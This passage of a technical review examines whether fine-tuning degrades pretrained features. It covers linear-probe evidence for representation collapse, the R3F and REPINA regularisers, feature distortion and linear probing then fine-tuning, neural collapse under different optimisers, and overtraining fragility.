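The original evidence for representation collapse came from linear probes. Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained text encoder, in several ways and trained linear heads for other tasks on the resulting features. Ordinary fine-tuning gave the worst features and their own methods gave the best. They did not measure RoBERTa's features before fine-tuning, so this ranking does not show that ordinary fine-tuning damaged them. A later study of image classifiers compared features before and after fine-tuning and found that they had improved.

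### R3F and R4F

Aghajanyan and colleagues started from the idea of a trust region, a limit on how much a model may change in one training step. They wanted to limit the change in the distribution of the features but had no direct access to it, so they controlled the model's outputs instead. SMART, an earlier method, searches for the tiny change to an input that alters the prediction most, then penalises the size of that alteration. The search requires extra passes through the network at every step. R3F (Robust Representations through Regularized Finetuning) replaces it with random noise:

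L_R3F = L + λ · KL_S( g(f(x)) ‖ g(f(x + z)) ).

L is the ordinary task loss, and λ sets the penalty's strength. The input x is a sequence of embeddings, the vectors that represent the tokens before the first layer, and z is noise on the scale of 0.00001. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. Its value depends on the order of the two distributions, so the symmetric version adds both orders: KL_S(P ‖ Q) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P). The penalty is zero when noise leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged and grows as the predictions become more sensitive to noise.

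R4F also constrains the head by dividing each of its weight matrices by that matrix's largest singular value. This makes the head 1-Lipschitz, meaning that the outputs for two inputs can differ by no more than their features do. The constraint is meant to stop the head from changing freely, so that controlling the outputs gives more control over the features. A training step with R3F or R4F takes about as much computation as four forward passes through the network, compared with three for standard fine-tuning and at least six for SMART.

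Neither method compares the current features with the pretrained ones. R3F compares the current model's predictions for an input and a noisy copy of it. In the toy encoder with 1,000 directions, the sentiment head uses only the sentiment direction, so fine-tuning could flatten the topic direction without raising the penalty. An appendix to the 2020 paper contains an argument that limiting the change in outputs also limits the change in features, but it uses a change of variables that requires an invertible head. A real classification head reduces hundreds of features to two or three scores, so the features can change in many ways without changing the scores. Only experiments can show whether R3F preserves features for other tasks.

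### The original probing experiments

Aghajanyan and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on SST-2, which asks whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. They then froze the encoder and trained a linear layer for each of six other tasks from GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests. These tasks cover entailment, paraphrase, duplicate questions, grammar and whether a sentence answers a question. On all six, R3F or R4F scored highest and standard fine-tuning scored lowest.

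They then fine-tuned the SST-2 model on three more tasks in turn (QNLI, QQP and RTE) and trained a fresh sentiment probe after each stage. The probe's score fell with standard fine-tuning and changed much less with R4F. Finally, they ran through the four-task sequence three times, probing each task just before the model trained on it. They expected the scores to rise from one cycle to the next, because after the first cycle the model had already trained on every task. The model retained more of that earlier training with R4F than with standard fine-tuning.

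*Better Finetuning by Reducing Representational Collapse* (2021) defines collapse as a loss relative to the pretrained model, but none of its probe comparisons includes that model. The charts in the published version compare standard fine-tuning, SMART, R3F and R4F in the first experiment, and only standard fine-tuning and R4F in the others. They can therefore rank the methods, but they can't show whether any of them caused collapse. Suppose an entailment probe scored 60% after standard fine-tuning and 65% after R4F. If the pretrained features scored 70%, both methods would have caused collapse, R4F less than standard fine-tuning, whereas a pretrained score of 55% would mean that both had improved the features.

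The chain of tasks does have a baseline, the sentiment probe's score immediately after fine-tuning on SST-2, so the later fall in that score is a real loss. But fine-tuning on SST-2 had made sentiment easier to extract, and the later stages may have removed only that gain. The result is therefore good evidence that standard fine-tuning erodes what a model learned in earlier fine-tuning, but weaker evidence that it erodes what the model learned in pretraining.

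### REPINA and a larger set of probes

Razdaibiedina and colleagues repeated the first design on a larger scale with BERT-large, a similar encoder. Their method, REPINA, penalises the squared error between the pretrained features and a function φ of the current ones. In REPINA-I, φ is the identity, so any departure from the pretrained features adds to the loss. In REPINA-MLP, φ is a two-layer network trained alongside the encoder, so the features can change without penalty as long as this network can map them back.

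Razdaibiedina and colleagues prove that when φ is linear, the penalty is the average error of an infinite family of linear probes. Each probe's task is to predict the number u·f₀(x) for every input x, where u is a random vector drawn from a standard normal distribution. A linear head solves this task perfectly on the pretrained features. On the fine-tuned features, the best linear head leaves a squared error of ‖(I − P)Z₀u‖², where the rows of Z₀ are the pretrained feature vectors and P is the projection onto the answers that a linear head can produce from the fine-tuned features. Averaged over u, this error is ‖(I − P)Z₀‖², which is the smallest penalty that any linear φ can achieve. The penalty covers only inputs from the fine-tuning set, so if an encoder is fine-tuned on film reviews, the penalty doesn't directly protect its features of news articles.

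The researchers compared seven fine-tuning methods, running 12 probes for each of eight fine-tuning tasks. The table shows the average probe scores beside GM-10, the geometric mean of the ten largest eigenvalues, one of their measures of diversity. They report GM-10 averaged over 13 fine-tuning tasks. The last column averages their GM-10 values over only the eight tasks used for probing.

| Fine-tuning method | Mean probe score | GM-10, 13 tasks | GM-10, 8 probed tasks |
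|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.4 | 92.1 | 62.9 |
| Noisy copies of the training inputs | 41.7 | 118.6 | 78.3 |
| Penalty on movement of the weights | 43.2 | 118.0 | 77.8 |
| Random restart of the top layers | 44.0 | 90.9 | 54.1 |
| R3F | 38.5 | 93.2 | 53.8 |
| REPINA-I | 48.1 | 135.0 | 114.0 |
| REPINA-MLP | 47.1 | 91.2 | 72.3 |

The probe scores are averages of accuracies, F1 scores and correlation coefficients, so their absolute level means little. A head that gives every input the same label scores 81 on one task and 0 on some others, for an average of about 32. Standard fine-tuning is only about 7 points above that average, and REPINA-I about 16. Like the 2020 comparison, this one omits the original BERT-large, so it shows that REPINA leaves more usable features than standard fine-tuning, but not how either compares with no fine-tuning.

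### R3F without an advantage

In these experiments R3F scored 38.5, slightly below standard fine-tuning, although its advantage on such probes was the main evidence for collapse in 2020. It did better than standard fine-tuning after three of the eight tasks and worse after the other five. Razdaibiedina and colleagues used BERT-large instead of RoBERTa, did not fine-tune on SST-2 before probing, capped several large datasets at 10,000 examples, and used a learning rate of 0.00002 throughout, two to four times the rates in the 2020 study. Any of these differences could explain the conflicting results. At the least, R3F's benefit does not carry over reliably to a new model and new settings.

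Failed training runs may also have affected the probe averages. Fine-tuning BERT-large sometimes fails, leaving a model that does no better on its own task than always guessing the most common label. About a third of the standard runs in this study failed, while none of the REPINA-I runs did. The probe scores suggest that the averages include failed runs. After standard fine-tuning on RTE, a small entailment dataset, all 12 probes scored the same as a head that gives every input the same label, and GM-10 was 0.01. The probes also scored at this level after standard fine-tuning on MNLI, a larger entailment dataset, and nearly so after R3F on QQP.

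Such an encoder has collapsed, since its features hardly vary from one input to the next. But it has also failed at the task it trained on, whereas the 2020 definition describes a model that retains the information needed for its own task and loses the rest. The two problems may have different causes and remedies. Excluding RTE and MNLI for every method gives averages of 41.1 for standard fine-tuning, 38.6 for R3F, 47.0 for REPINA-I and 47.8 for REPINA-MLP. Failed runs therefore explain part of REPINA-I's advantage but not most of it, and R3F still averages below standard fine-tuning without them.

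After standard fine-tuning, the largest eigenvalue made up at least 94% of the total in 10 of the 13 tasks. Some of the low scores may therefore come from probes whose training stopped before they made much use of the weaker directions, which could still have held the information.

### Better probes with the same diversity

The MLP variant of REPINA raises the mean probe score by almost eight points over standard fine-tuning, but their mean GM-10 values are nearly the same, at 91.2 and 92.1. The probe and GM-10 averages cover different fine-tuning tasks, so this doesn't show that GM-10 is insensitive to a large functional difference. ChemProt, which was not in the probing experiment, has GM-10 values between 446 and 647 and dominates the 13-task GM-10 average. Over the eight probed tasks, GM-10 averages 72.3 for REPINA-MLP and 62.9 for standard fine-tuning, and REPINA-MLP has the higher value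 after six of the eight.

A smaller mismatch between probe scores and diversity remains. After fine-tuning on AG News, a news-topic dataset, REPINA-MLP had better probe scores than standard fine-tuning (47.8 against 41.1) but lower diversity (179 against 220). The same happened after fine-tuning on SciCite, a dataset of citations. Restarting the top layers from random values also gave better probe scores overall than standard fine-tuning, but lower diversity whichever set of tasks is used.

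Across all seven methods, the rank correlation between GM-10 and the probe score is 0.07 when the score is averaged over the 13 tasks and 0.57 when only the matched tasks are used. With GM-5, which uses only the five largest eigenvalues, the correlation with the 13-task average is 0.68. Seven methods are too few to estimate a correlation well, and this one depends heavily on analysis choices, namely which tasks and how many eigenvalues to include. The results are compatible with a moderate link between diversity and function in this setting, but they do not justify replacing the probes with GM-10.

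### Layers and token positions

Researchers usually probe the last layer because the head uses it. In an encoder such as BERT, the last layers may also be the ones that most need to change. Razdaibiedina and colleagues cite work by Zhang and colleagues (2020) in which fine-tuning improved when the top layers started from random weights. In their own probes, starting these layers this way raised the average from 39.4 to 44.0, even though it discards everything those layers learned in pretraining. Part of the gain probably came from stability, since only about 5% of these runs failed.

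The researchers also varied which of BERT-large's 24 layers had its features kept close to their pretrained values by REPINA-I. With 1,000 training examples, average performance on the fine-tuning tasks was 79.7 with the penalty on an intermediate layer, 77.3 with no penalty, and 74.5 with the penalty on the top layer. The researchers could choose layer 5, 10 or 20 as the intermediate layer for each task, which gave that option some advantage. With 250 or 500 examples, penalising the top layer helped slightly, but less than penalising an intermediate layer. The drop below standard fine-tuning at 1,000 examples suggests that keeping the top layer near its pretrained state can interfere with learning the task.

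A fine-tuned model can therefore have a poor probe score at the last layer and still have useful features in lower layers. A developer who wanted a topic classifier could attach the new head to layer 10 of the sentiment encoder instead of layer 24. The 2020 definition does not specify a layer, and a claim that "the representation" collapsed may be true of one layer but not another.

In large language models, probe results can depend on which token position is probed. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares base models with their post-trained versions, which were trained further after pretraining, on a task about the authorship of texts. Probe results on the text's own tokens changed little with post-training. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, probes could still decode the information, but in four of six model families they did so less well on at least one collection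 of texts than they had before post-training.

The researchers also copied internal states from one version of a model into the other. In both models they tested, copying the states at positions after the text, from layer 14 onward, transferred the change between versions. This suggests that post-training mostly changed how the models used information about the text and left the information at the text's own tokens nearly intact. Probing only the last position would have suggested a more general loss of information.

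### Classifiers that only looked damaged

Mai, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning is Fine, if Calibrated*, include the pretrained baseline that the text studies lack. They took image classifiers trained on many classes and fine-tuned them on about half of those classes in a new style of image. One network, for example, had learned 1,000 classes from photographs. They fine-tuned it on sketches of 500 of those classes, then tested it on sketches of all 1,000.

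After fine-tuning, the network showed catastrophic forgetting by the usual standard. Its average accuracy over two ImageNet variants, one of sketches and one of paintings, cartoons and similar renditions, rose from 23.5% to 81.3% on the classes in the fine-tuning data and fell from 23.8% to 3.5% on the absent classes.

Mai and colleagues tested the features separately from the head and found that fine-tuning made them better at separating classes absent from the fine-tuning data. They used held-out images to compute the average feature vector of every class, including the absent ones, then assigned each test image to the class with the nearest average. Because they first scaled the features to equal length, this amounts to a linear classifier whose weights come from the class means, so it works as a simple linear probe. On the absent classes of the ImageNet variants, fine-tuning raised the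 probe's accuracy from 32.5% to 50.5%. On Office-Home, a set of 65 kinds of everyday object in four visual styles, accuracy rose from 73.7% to 75.8%.

The fault lay in the scale of the head's scores. The probability that the classifier gives to an absent class c is a product of two factors:

p(c | x) = p(absent group | x) × p(c | x, absent group).

The first factor is the probability that the image belongs to any of the absent classes, and the second is the probability that it belongs to class c if so. Accuracy when choosing only among the absent classes rose during the first few rounds of training and then stayed stable. The first factor fell steadily, because no fine-tuning example rewarded a high score for an absent class. Suppose a sketch of a car gets scores of 4 for "car" and 2 for "truck", both absent classes, and 6 for "dog", a fine-tuning class. The classifier still ranks "car" above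 "truck", but it predicts "dog".

The correction adds one constant, γ, to the scores of all absent classes. With γ = 3 the scores become 7, 5 and 6, and the answer is "car". Mai and colleagues propose two ways to choose γ without any images of the absent classes. The logit-gap method sets γ to the average difference, over the fine-tuning images, between the scores of incorrect fine-tuning classes and those of absent classes. The pseudo-absent method splits the fine-tuning classes into two groups, treats one group as absent, and picks the γ that balances accuracy between the two groups.

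In the table, the number before the slash is accuracy on the absent classes, and the number after it is accuracy on all classes. VTAB here means eight image-recognition datasets, for which the pretrained model was CLIP. The last row shows results for a model fine-tuned on every class.

| Model | ImageNet variants | VTAB | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 23.8 / 23.6 | 57.4 / 58.3 | 65.5 / 63.8 |
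| Fine-tuned | 3.5 / 43.3 | 39.1 / 62.8 | 22.4 / 53.5 |
| Fine-tuned, logit-gap γ | 30.5 / 55.9 | 48.2 / 66.8 | 44.9 / 65.0 |
| Fine-tuned, pseudo-absent γ | 54.0 / 57.1 | 67.8 / 57.4 | 63.1 / 72.2 |
| Fine-tuned on all classes | 69.8 / 71.1 | 81.3 / 80.6 | 82.9 / 82.1 |

A single number thus recovered most or all of the lost accuracy in several cases, which would have been impossible if the features had stopped separating the absent classes. That number can be hard to choose. On VTAB, the pseudo-absent method overcorrected and reduced overall accuracy from 62.8% to 57.4%. Training on the absent classes would have helped much more, as the gap to the last row shows.

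Mai and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why the features improve. In a simple two-layer linear network, a training step changes the features of an image from an absent class by a weighted sum of the feature changes that would reduce the loss on the fine-tuning images, with the most similar images weighted most. If the move from photographs to sketches affects cars and buses similarly, learning to recognise sketched buses also improves the features of sketched cars.

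The result may not apply more widely. The absent classes came from the same new domain as the fine-tuning classes, so fine-tuning could teach the model something useful about them. The gains were smaller when the researchers fine-tuned only on dogs, mammals or animals and the absent classes included things like televisions and trucks. They did not test whether the features still worked for the original photographs. The sentiment encoder is less likely to benefit, because learning sentiment from film reviews may teach it little about topic or grammar.

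The results also depended on the optimiser. They held across a wide range of settings with stochastic gradient descent, the simplest standard training algorithm, but with Adam and other adaptive optimisers, performance fell noticeably unless the learning rate and weight decay were small. Both text studies used versions of Adam, which may be one reason they suggest more damage.

The same test did detect damage when Mai and colleagues froze the head and trained only the feature extractor. Accuracy on the absent classes of Office-Home fell from 73.7% to 69.5%. They hypothesise that training always pushes down the scores of absent classes, and that when the head cannot change, the features must change instead. The drop is a functional loss relative to the pretrained model, but it was measured on one set of related classes rather than a broad range of tasks.

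### What a probe can establish

A probe can find information in a model's features that the model itself does not use. In Mai and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning improved the features for classes absent from the fine-tuning data, but the fine-tuned classifiers still misclassified nearly all images of those classes on the ImageNet variants.

A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the classifier may have had too little data or training. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) checked its probe on artificial features. The probe reached 100% accuracy on features that encoded the answer linearly, and about chance on features that did not. The researchers then applied it to a language model before and after a conversion that restricts each weight to three possible values. On MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, probe accuracy was 43.8%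 before the conversion, 26.7% after it, and 26.2% after subsequent supervised fine-tuning on example answers. Chance is 25%.

The effective rank of the features was 557.5 in the original model, 538.9 after conversion and 602.1 after fine-tuning. The final model used more directions than the original but had lost almost all the information the probe could find. Compressing the weights caused this loss, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary fine-tuning does the same. It does show that a rise in effective rank doesn't guarantee useful features.

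The probe may have detected the answer that the original model had already worked out, rather than the facts behind it, because its accuracy on that model's features was almost the same as the 44.7% accuracy of the model's own answers. A model could lose the ability to work out answers while its features still encode many of the relevant facts, and a probe for the correct option would miss those facts.

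Features can deteriorate long after outputs change. Luo and colleagues confirmed this delay with linear probes in their artificial-grammar experiment. They found a similar delay in two code-writing models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, but only in limited cases. A probe taken soon after fine-tuning begins may therefore miss a later loss, and results from short runs do not carry over to long ones.

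To test the sentiment encoder soundly, researchers would train linear heads for topic, entailment and grammar on both the pretrained and the fine-tuned features, using the same labelled examples and training until the heads converge. They would repeat this over several fine-tuning runs, separate the failed runs, and report the change in performance on each task. A drop on one task would show that fine-tuning had made the information needed for it harder for a linear head to use at the chosen layer, but that information could still be in the network, and untested tasks might not have suffered.

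## Why would fine-tuning damage features that were already good?

Fine-tuning can damage good features because its training data covers only some of the inputs the network will later receive. Gradient descent changes the features of inputs that resemble the training examples and leaves the rest unchanged, but it also changes the head, which all inputs share. Very long training can also erase the differences between inputs of the same class, because keeping them doesn't help reduce a classification loss. The amount of damage depends partly on how the model was pretrained, and some features that seem lost were never learned.

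### Feature distortion

*Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) analyses a network simple enough for exact proofs. The network computes vᵀBx, where x is an input of d numbers, the matrix B turns x into k features, and the head v turns the features into a prediction. The correct output is v\*ᵀB\*x. Pretraining has already produced a matrix B₀ close to B\*, so a good head for the pretrained features exists and the developer only needs to find it.

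Suppose the developer trains B and v together on squared error. For a training example x with target y, let r = y − vᵀBx be the remaining error. A gradient step changes B in proportion to r·v·xᵀ, so the features of any other input u change in proportion to

r (x·u) v.

This is zero when u is perpendicular to x. With many training examples, the features stay fixed for every input perpendicular to all of them. Updating the head can still change the predictions for those inputs, because all inputs share one head. After training, the head fits the new features of the training inputs, but it is applied to the old features of the perpendicular inputs. Kumar and colleagues call this uneven change "feature distortion".

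The same formula allows for improvement, as in Mai and colleagues' classifiers, when u overlaps with the training inputs and needs a similar change.

### The smallest case

Fine-tuning can damage a good feature even in a network with only two feature weights and a head. Suppose the network computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, and multiplies it by the head weight v. The correct output is x₁ + x₂ and pretraining has found b = (1, 1), so the feature is perfect and the right head is v = 1. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0) with target 1. The test input is (0, 1), whose correct output is also 1.

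A linear probe keeps b fixed, finds v = 1 and predicts 1 on the test input. Full fine-tuning from v = 0 changes both layers. With r = 1 − b₁v, gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps) gives

db₁/dt = r v,  db₂/dt = 0,  dv/dt = r b₁.

The weight b₂ never changes because the training input has x₂ = 0. Multiplying the first equation by b₁ and the last by v gives the same right-hand side, r b₁v, so b₁² − v² keeps its starting value of 1. Training ends when b₁v = 1. Substituting v = 1/b₁ gives b₁⁴ − b₁² − 1 = 0, so b₁ ≈ 1.272 and v ≈ 0.786. The network fits its training example exactly but predicts v·b₂ ≈ 0.786 on the test input. Because b₁ grew, the training example needed only a smaller head v, which is too small for the unchanged b₂.

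| Method | Final b | Final v | Prediction on (1, 0) | Prediction on (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0 | (1.272, 1) | 0.786 | 1 | 0.786 |
| Full fine-tuning from v = 0.5 | (1.201, 1) | 0.832 | 1 | 0.832 |
| Probe, then full fine-tuning | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Some of this error comes from the head and some from the feature. If the developer refits the head on both inputs after fine-tuning from v = 0, the best value is v ≈ 0.868, which gives predictions of 1.104 and 0.868. Refitting removes about 38% of the total squared error. The rest is a functional loss in the feature, since a head on the pretrained feature could reach zero error.

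A mismatch can also arise without distortion. *A Step Towards Forgetting* (2026) reports that rotating a model's activations could still affect its behaviour, depending on the model's state, even though rotation preserves the distances between activations.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Kumar and colleagues prove that distortion causes out-of-distribution error under four main assumptions:

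- The training inputs span m dimensions, with m < d − k, so many directions are missing from the training data.
- The out-of-distribution inputs vary in every direction.
- None of the directions that the pretrained features respond to lies entirely within the span of the training inputs.
- The head starts at random values or zero, as is usual in fine-tuning.

At every moment of training, the out-of-distribution error L then satisfies

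√L ≥ √σ · [ (c/√k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w\*‖) / (1 + ‖w\*‖)² − ε ].

Here σ is the smallest eigenvalue of the second-moment matrix of the out-of-distribution inputs, ε is the error in the pretrained features, and w\* = B\*ᵀv\* is the weight vector of the correct function. The number c measures how much of the pretrained feature directions lies outside the training span in the worst case, and φ² = |(v₀·v\*)² − (v\*·v\*)²| measures the misalignment between the starting head v₀ and the correct head v\*.

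The proof generalises the conserved quantity in the small example. The head must come close to v\* to predict well outside the training span, where the features are fixed. But vvᵀ − BBᵀ stays constant during training, so the head can't move that far without large changes to the features inside the training span, which cause errors there. The small example falls just outside the theorem's conditions because m and d − k both equal 1, but its error comes from the same relation between head and features.

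Stopping early cannot solve the problem, because the bound holds throughout training. But the bound is useful only when the pretrained features are good, since a large ε makes the right-hand side negative. A linear probe has no out-of-distribution error if the features are perfect and the training data covers them. If the features are imperfect, the probe usually can't fit even the training distribution exactly, and full fine-tuning does better on that distribution because it can correct the features.

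### Training the head first

Kumar and colleagues' remedy is linear probing then fine-tuning (LP-FT), which first trains the head on frozen features, then trains the whole network starting from that head. In the small example, the probe leaves no training error, so the gradients are zero and fine-tuning changes nothing. Their proof that LP-FT works covers only perfect features, for which probing alone would be enough, so the case for using it in practice rests on experiments.

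The experiments tested image classifiers on ten distribution shifts. One model was trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clip art and paintings, while another was trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe. The table shows average accuracy.

| Method | In-distribution | Out-of-distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
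| LP-FT | 85.7% | 68.9% |

LP-FT gained about 1 point in-distribution and 10 points out-of-distribution over full fine-tuning. It did better on all ten shifts, though about a quarter of the average gain came from the sketch model, which gained 25 points. Even when the researchers used out-of-distribution test data to choose the stopping point and learning rate, full fine-tuning reached 61.3%, compared with 67.1% for probing.

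Full fine-tuning beat probing in the cases where this is consistent with the theory. With a weaker pretrained model, it scored 71% out-of-distribution on an animal dataset, compared with 66% for probing. It also scored almost ten points higher on CIFAR-10.1, a test set designed to resemble the training data closely.

Measurements of the features are strong evidence that a good starting head preserves them, but weaker evidence that uneven movement caused the loss of accuracy. On the animal dataset, full fine-tuning moved in-distribution features by an average distance of 0.0188 and out-of-distribution features by 0.0167, while LP-FT moved them by only 0.0011 and 0.0009. Full fine-tuning moved the in-distribution features more, as predicted, but the gap is small compared with the linear theory, in which features of perpendicular inputs do not move at all.

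### Later work on LP-FT

LP-FT also reduces feature change by enlarging the head. Tomihari and Sato (2024), in *Understanding Linear Probing then Fine-tuning Language Models from NTK Perspective*, analysed Transformers using an approximation that holds when weights stay near their starting values. In the two-weight notation, a feature change of Δb changes the output by v·Δb, so a head of size 10 needs only a tenth of the feature change that a head of size 1 needs for the same change in output. Probing enlarged the head more than ordinary fine-tuning did, because only the head could change to reduce the loss. However, a larger head can make predicted probabilities too extreme. Tomihari and Sato correct this with temperature scaling, which divides all the scores by one constant.

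LP-FT may also help by making training runs more alike. *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2022) reports that, with BERT on the entailment dataset MNLI, separate LP-FT runs ended in more similar regions of weight space than separate full fine-tuning runs did. This suggests that the benefit of LP-FT may come partly from avoiding regions that generalise badly.

Linear probing followed by full fine-tuning (LP-FT) may only postpone distortion when the new task needs a feature that pretraining did not supply. *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks* (Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) studies a network that has learned m of the m + 1 features it needs. During probing, the head gives the existing features the wrong weights to compensate for the missing one. As the network learns the missing feature during full fine-tuning, those weights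 must change again, and the pretrained features change with them.

In Boursier and Flammarion's simulation with 20 pretrained features, LP-FT did well at first but ended with about as much distortion as full fine-tuning. They measured distortion by refitting the head to the pretraining task and recording the error, so the result reflects a functional loss and not merely a mismatch with the old head.

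Their alternative is to train the head much faster than the features. If the head trains infinitely fast, it is always the best head for the current features. An unused unit, which starts with very small weights, then changes direction much faster than the pretrained units, so it can learn the missing feature while they stay almost still. Boursier and Flammarion prove that learning the missing feature this way takes on the order of d examples, where d is the input dimension, however many features the network already has. Learning all the features from scratch would take at least on the order of m·d examples. The proof assumes that the features are perpendicular and that d is large compared with m².

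In the simulation, the fast head caused almost no distortion, and a penalty on moving the feature weights away from their pretrained values also worked well. But Kumar and colleagues found that LP-FT did better than both a faster head and explicit penalties on their animal dataset.

### Why long training removes differences within a class

Neural collapse, in which the features of each class shrink to their mean, has a different cause. A classification loss depends only on the scores the head computes. Suppose the sentiment encoder represents a positive review of a sports film as (2, 1) and a positive review of a political film as (2, −1), and the head uses only the first number. Replacing both vectors with (2, 0) changes neither score but erases the difference in topic. It also reduces each vector's squared length from 5 to 4, so a training method that pushes features to be small will push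 these two towards the collapsed version.

Researchers make this argument precise with the unconstrained feature model. It treats the last-layer feature vector of each training example, hₙ, as a free variable instead of the output of earlier layers. Training then chooses the feature vectors and the head's weight matrix W to minimise

Σ loss(Whₙ, yₙ) + (λ/2) Σ ‖hₙ‖² + (λ/2) ‖W‖²,

where yₙ is the correct label and λ is the strength of the penalty on size. Take all the examples of one class and replace their feature vectors with the class mean. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is a convex function of h, so its average over the class cannot rise. The sum of the squared lengths falls by the sum of the squared distances from the mean. Any solution with variation inside a class can therefore be improved, and the best solution has none.

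The size penalty also explains how the classes are arranged. A head vector of a given length produces the highest score for its class when it points in the same direction as the class mean. When classes are equally common, spreading the means evenly separates every pair without making any mean longer than necessary.

A real network has less freedom because weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, acts on weights that all inputs share, not on each feature vector separately. The loss also pushes strongly towards separating the classes but only weakly towards removing harmless variation within them. Neural collapse therefore typically develops late, and a short fine-tuning run may stop well before it appears.

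### The effect of the optimiser

Whether the full pattern appears depends on how the optimiser applies weight decay. *Optimizer choice matters for the emergence of Neural Collapse* reports more than 3,900 training runs, mostly of two small image networks. Networks trained with Adam or ordinary stochastic gradient descent often approached neural collapse, while those trained with AdamW did not. Adam adds weight decay to the gradient before rescaling it separately for each weight, whereas AdamW shrinks the weights in a separate step.

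The paper's proof uses the fact that the head's weight vectors, one per class, must sum to zero in full neural collapse. Under stochastic gradient descent, the cross-entropy gradients cancel across classes and leave this sum unchanged, so weight decay shrinks it to zero exponentially. A simplified version of AdamW uses only the sign of each gradient, so its updates do not generally cancel. If the features are held fixed in the collapsed arrangement, the squared size of the sum settles at a value proportional to (K − 2)²/λ², where K is the number of classes and λ is the weight decay strength. This value is positive for three or more classes but zero for two, so the proof does not rule out full collapse in a two-class task such as sentiment classification.

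However, AdamW does not necessarily preserve the variation within classes. For each optimiser, the paper takes the run in which the head came closest to matching the class means. NC1, which measures within-class spread, was 0.01 for AdamW, 0.02 for stochastic gradient descent and 0.04 for Adam. AdamW's head matched the means much less closely, with an error of 0.49, against 0.13 and 0.17 for the other two. For someone reusing the features with a new head, the information in the within-class spread matters more than the old head's alignment.

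In another experiment, the researchers gradually replaced AdamW's form of weight decay with Adam's while keeping the total strength constant. The measures of neural collapse improved smoothly, but accuracy on held-out images hardly changed. All these networks started from random weights, so the experiments do not show how much the optimiser matters when the features are already good.

### What fine-tuning inherits from pretraining

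Two pretrained networks can make identical predictions and still respond differently to fine-tuning. Suppose each multiplies a feature weight by a head weight to get 4. The first has a feature weight of 4 and a head weight of 1, and the second has the reverse. If a developer replaces both heads with the same small value, the first network's feature is still four times as strong as the second's, so the first network can reuse it with a smaller change to its head.

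In *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026), Anguita, Locatello and colleagues trace such differences to the relative size of the layers' weights before pretraining. They study diagonal linear networks, in which each input coordinate has its own feature weight and head weight. Many solutions fit a small training set, and fine-tuning selects the one that minimises a penalty that depends on the starting weights. In the table, βᵢ is the fine-tuned coefficient of coordinate i and pᵢ is its pretrained one. "Rich" means that training reshapes the features, and "lazy" means that it mostly keeps them fixed.

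| Regime | Penalty | What fine-tuning favours |
|---|---|---|
| Rich, independent of pretraining | Σ \|βᵢ\| | A few coordinates, old or new |
| Lazy, dependent on pretraining | Σ βᵢ²/\|pᵢ\| | Pretrained coordinates with little adaptation |
| Lazy, independent of pretraining | Σ βᵢ² | Small coefficients spread over many coordinates |
| Rich, dependent on pretraining | Between the first two | A few coordinates, preferably pretrained ones |

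No initialisation gives fine-tuning both the strongest bias towards pretrained features and the strongest bias towards using only a few features. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers shift the balance towards using only a few. This helps when the new task needs only some of the pretrained features, but hurts when it needs all of them and pretraining learned them well.

Anguita and colleagues tested the idea by pretraining an image network on 98 classes and fine-tuning it on two others, repeating this for 50 random choices of classes. Smaller early layers generally improved accuracy on the new classes, although the ranking of individual settings was inconsistent. In the final layer, fine-tuning lowered the participation ratio, a count of the directions in use, while the remaining directions stayed aligned with the pretrained ones. This compression therefore accompanied better generalisation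 on the new task. The experiment did not test whether the discarded directions would have helped with other tasks.

Starting from a pretrained model can also reduce the amount of data needed, even if the pretrained coefficients are wrong for the new task. *Statistical Benefits of Fine-Tuning from Pretrained Initialization in Diagonal Linear Networks* (Declèves, Boursier and Flammarion, 2026) considers a target that depends on s of d coordinates, of which pretraining missed m. If there is no noise, and pretraining chose no irrelevant coordinates and gave the relevant ones it found the correct signs, about s + m·log(d) examples are enough, up to a constant factor. A standard method without this information needs about s·log(d). With d = 10,000, s = 100 and m = 10, the two expressions are about 190 and 920. Fine-tuning mainly reuses the knowledge of which coordinates matter and what signs their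 coefficients have, so it can change the coefficients without losing this knowledge.

### When longer pretraining makes a model fragile

More pretraining usually gives a better base model, but it can also make the model easier to damage. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (Springer, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) compared versions of OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter language model, saved at different points in pretraining. Before fine-tuning, the version pretrained on 3 trillion tokens was better than the version pretrained on 2.3 trillion. After both were fine-tuned on instructions, it scored up to 3% lower on an instruction-following test and about 2% lower on several general benchmarks. The researchers did not see this reversal in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

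They then trained much smaller models and added random noise of a fixed size to the weights. The longer the pretraining, the more the noise worsened the model's predictions of ordinary text. Fine-tuning with a fixed learning rate had the same effect. Past some point, the extra fragility outweighed the benefit of further pretraining.

A standard approximation shows why. If fine-tuning moves the weights by Δ, the rise in the pretraining loss is roughly

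½ ‖Δ‖² κ,

where κ is the curvature of the loss in the direction of movement. Doubling either the curvature or the squared distance doubles the damage. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, attribute the fragility to the gradual lowering of the learning rate during pretraining, which lets the model settle where the curvature is high. This may not be the whole explanation. Springer and colleagues lowered the rate to zero in all of their small-model runs, and the longer runs were still more fragile, though they also spent more steps at low rates.

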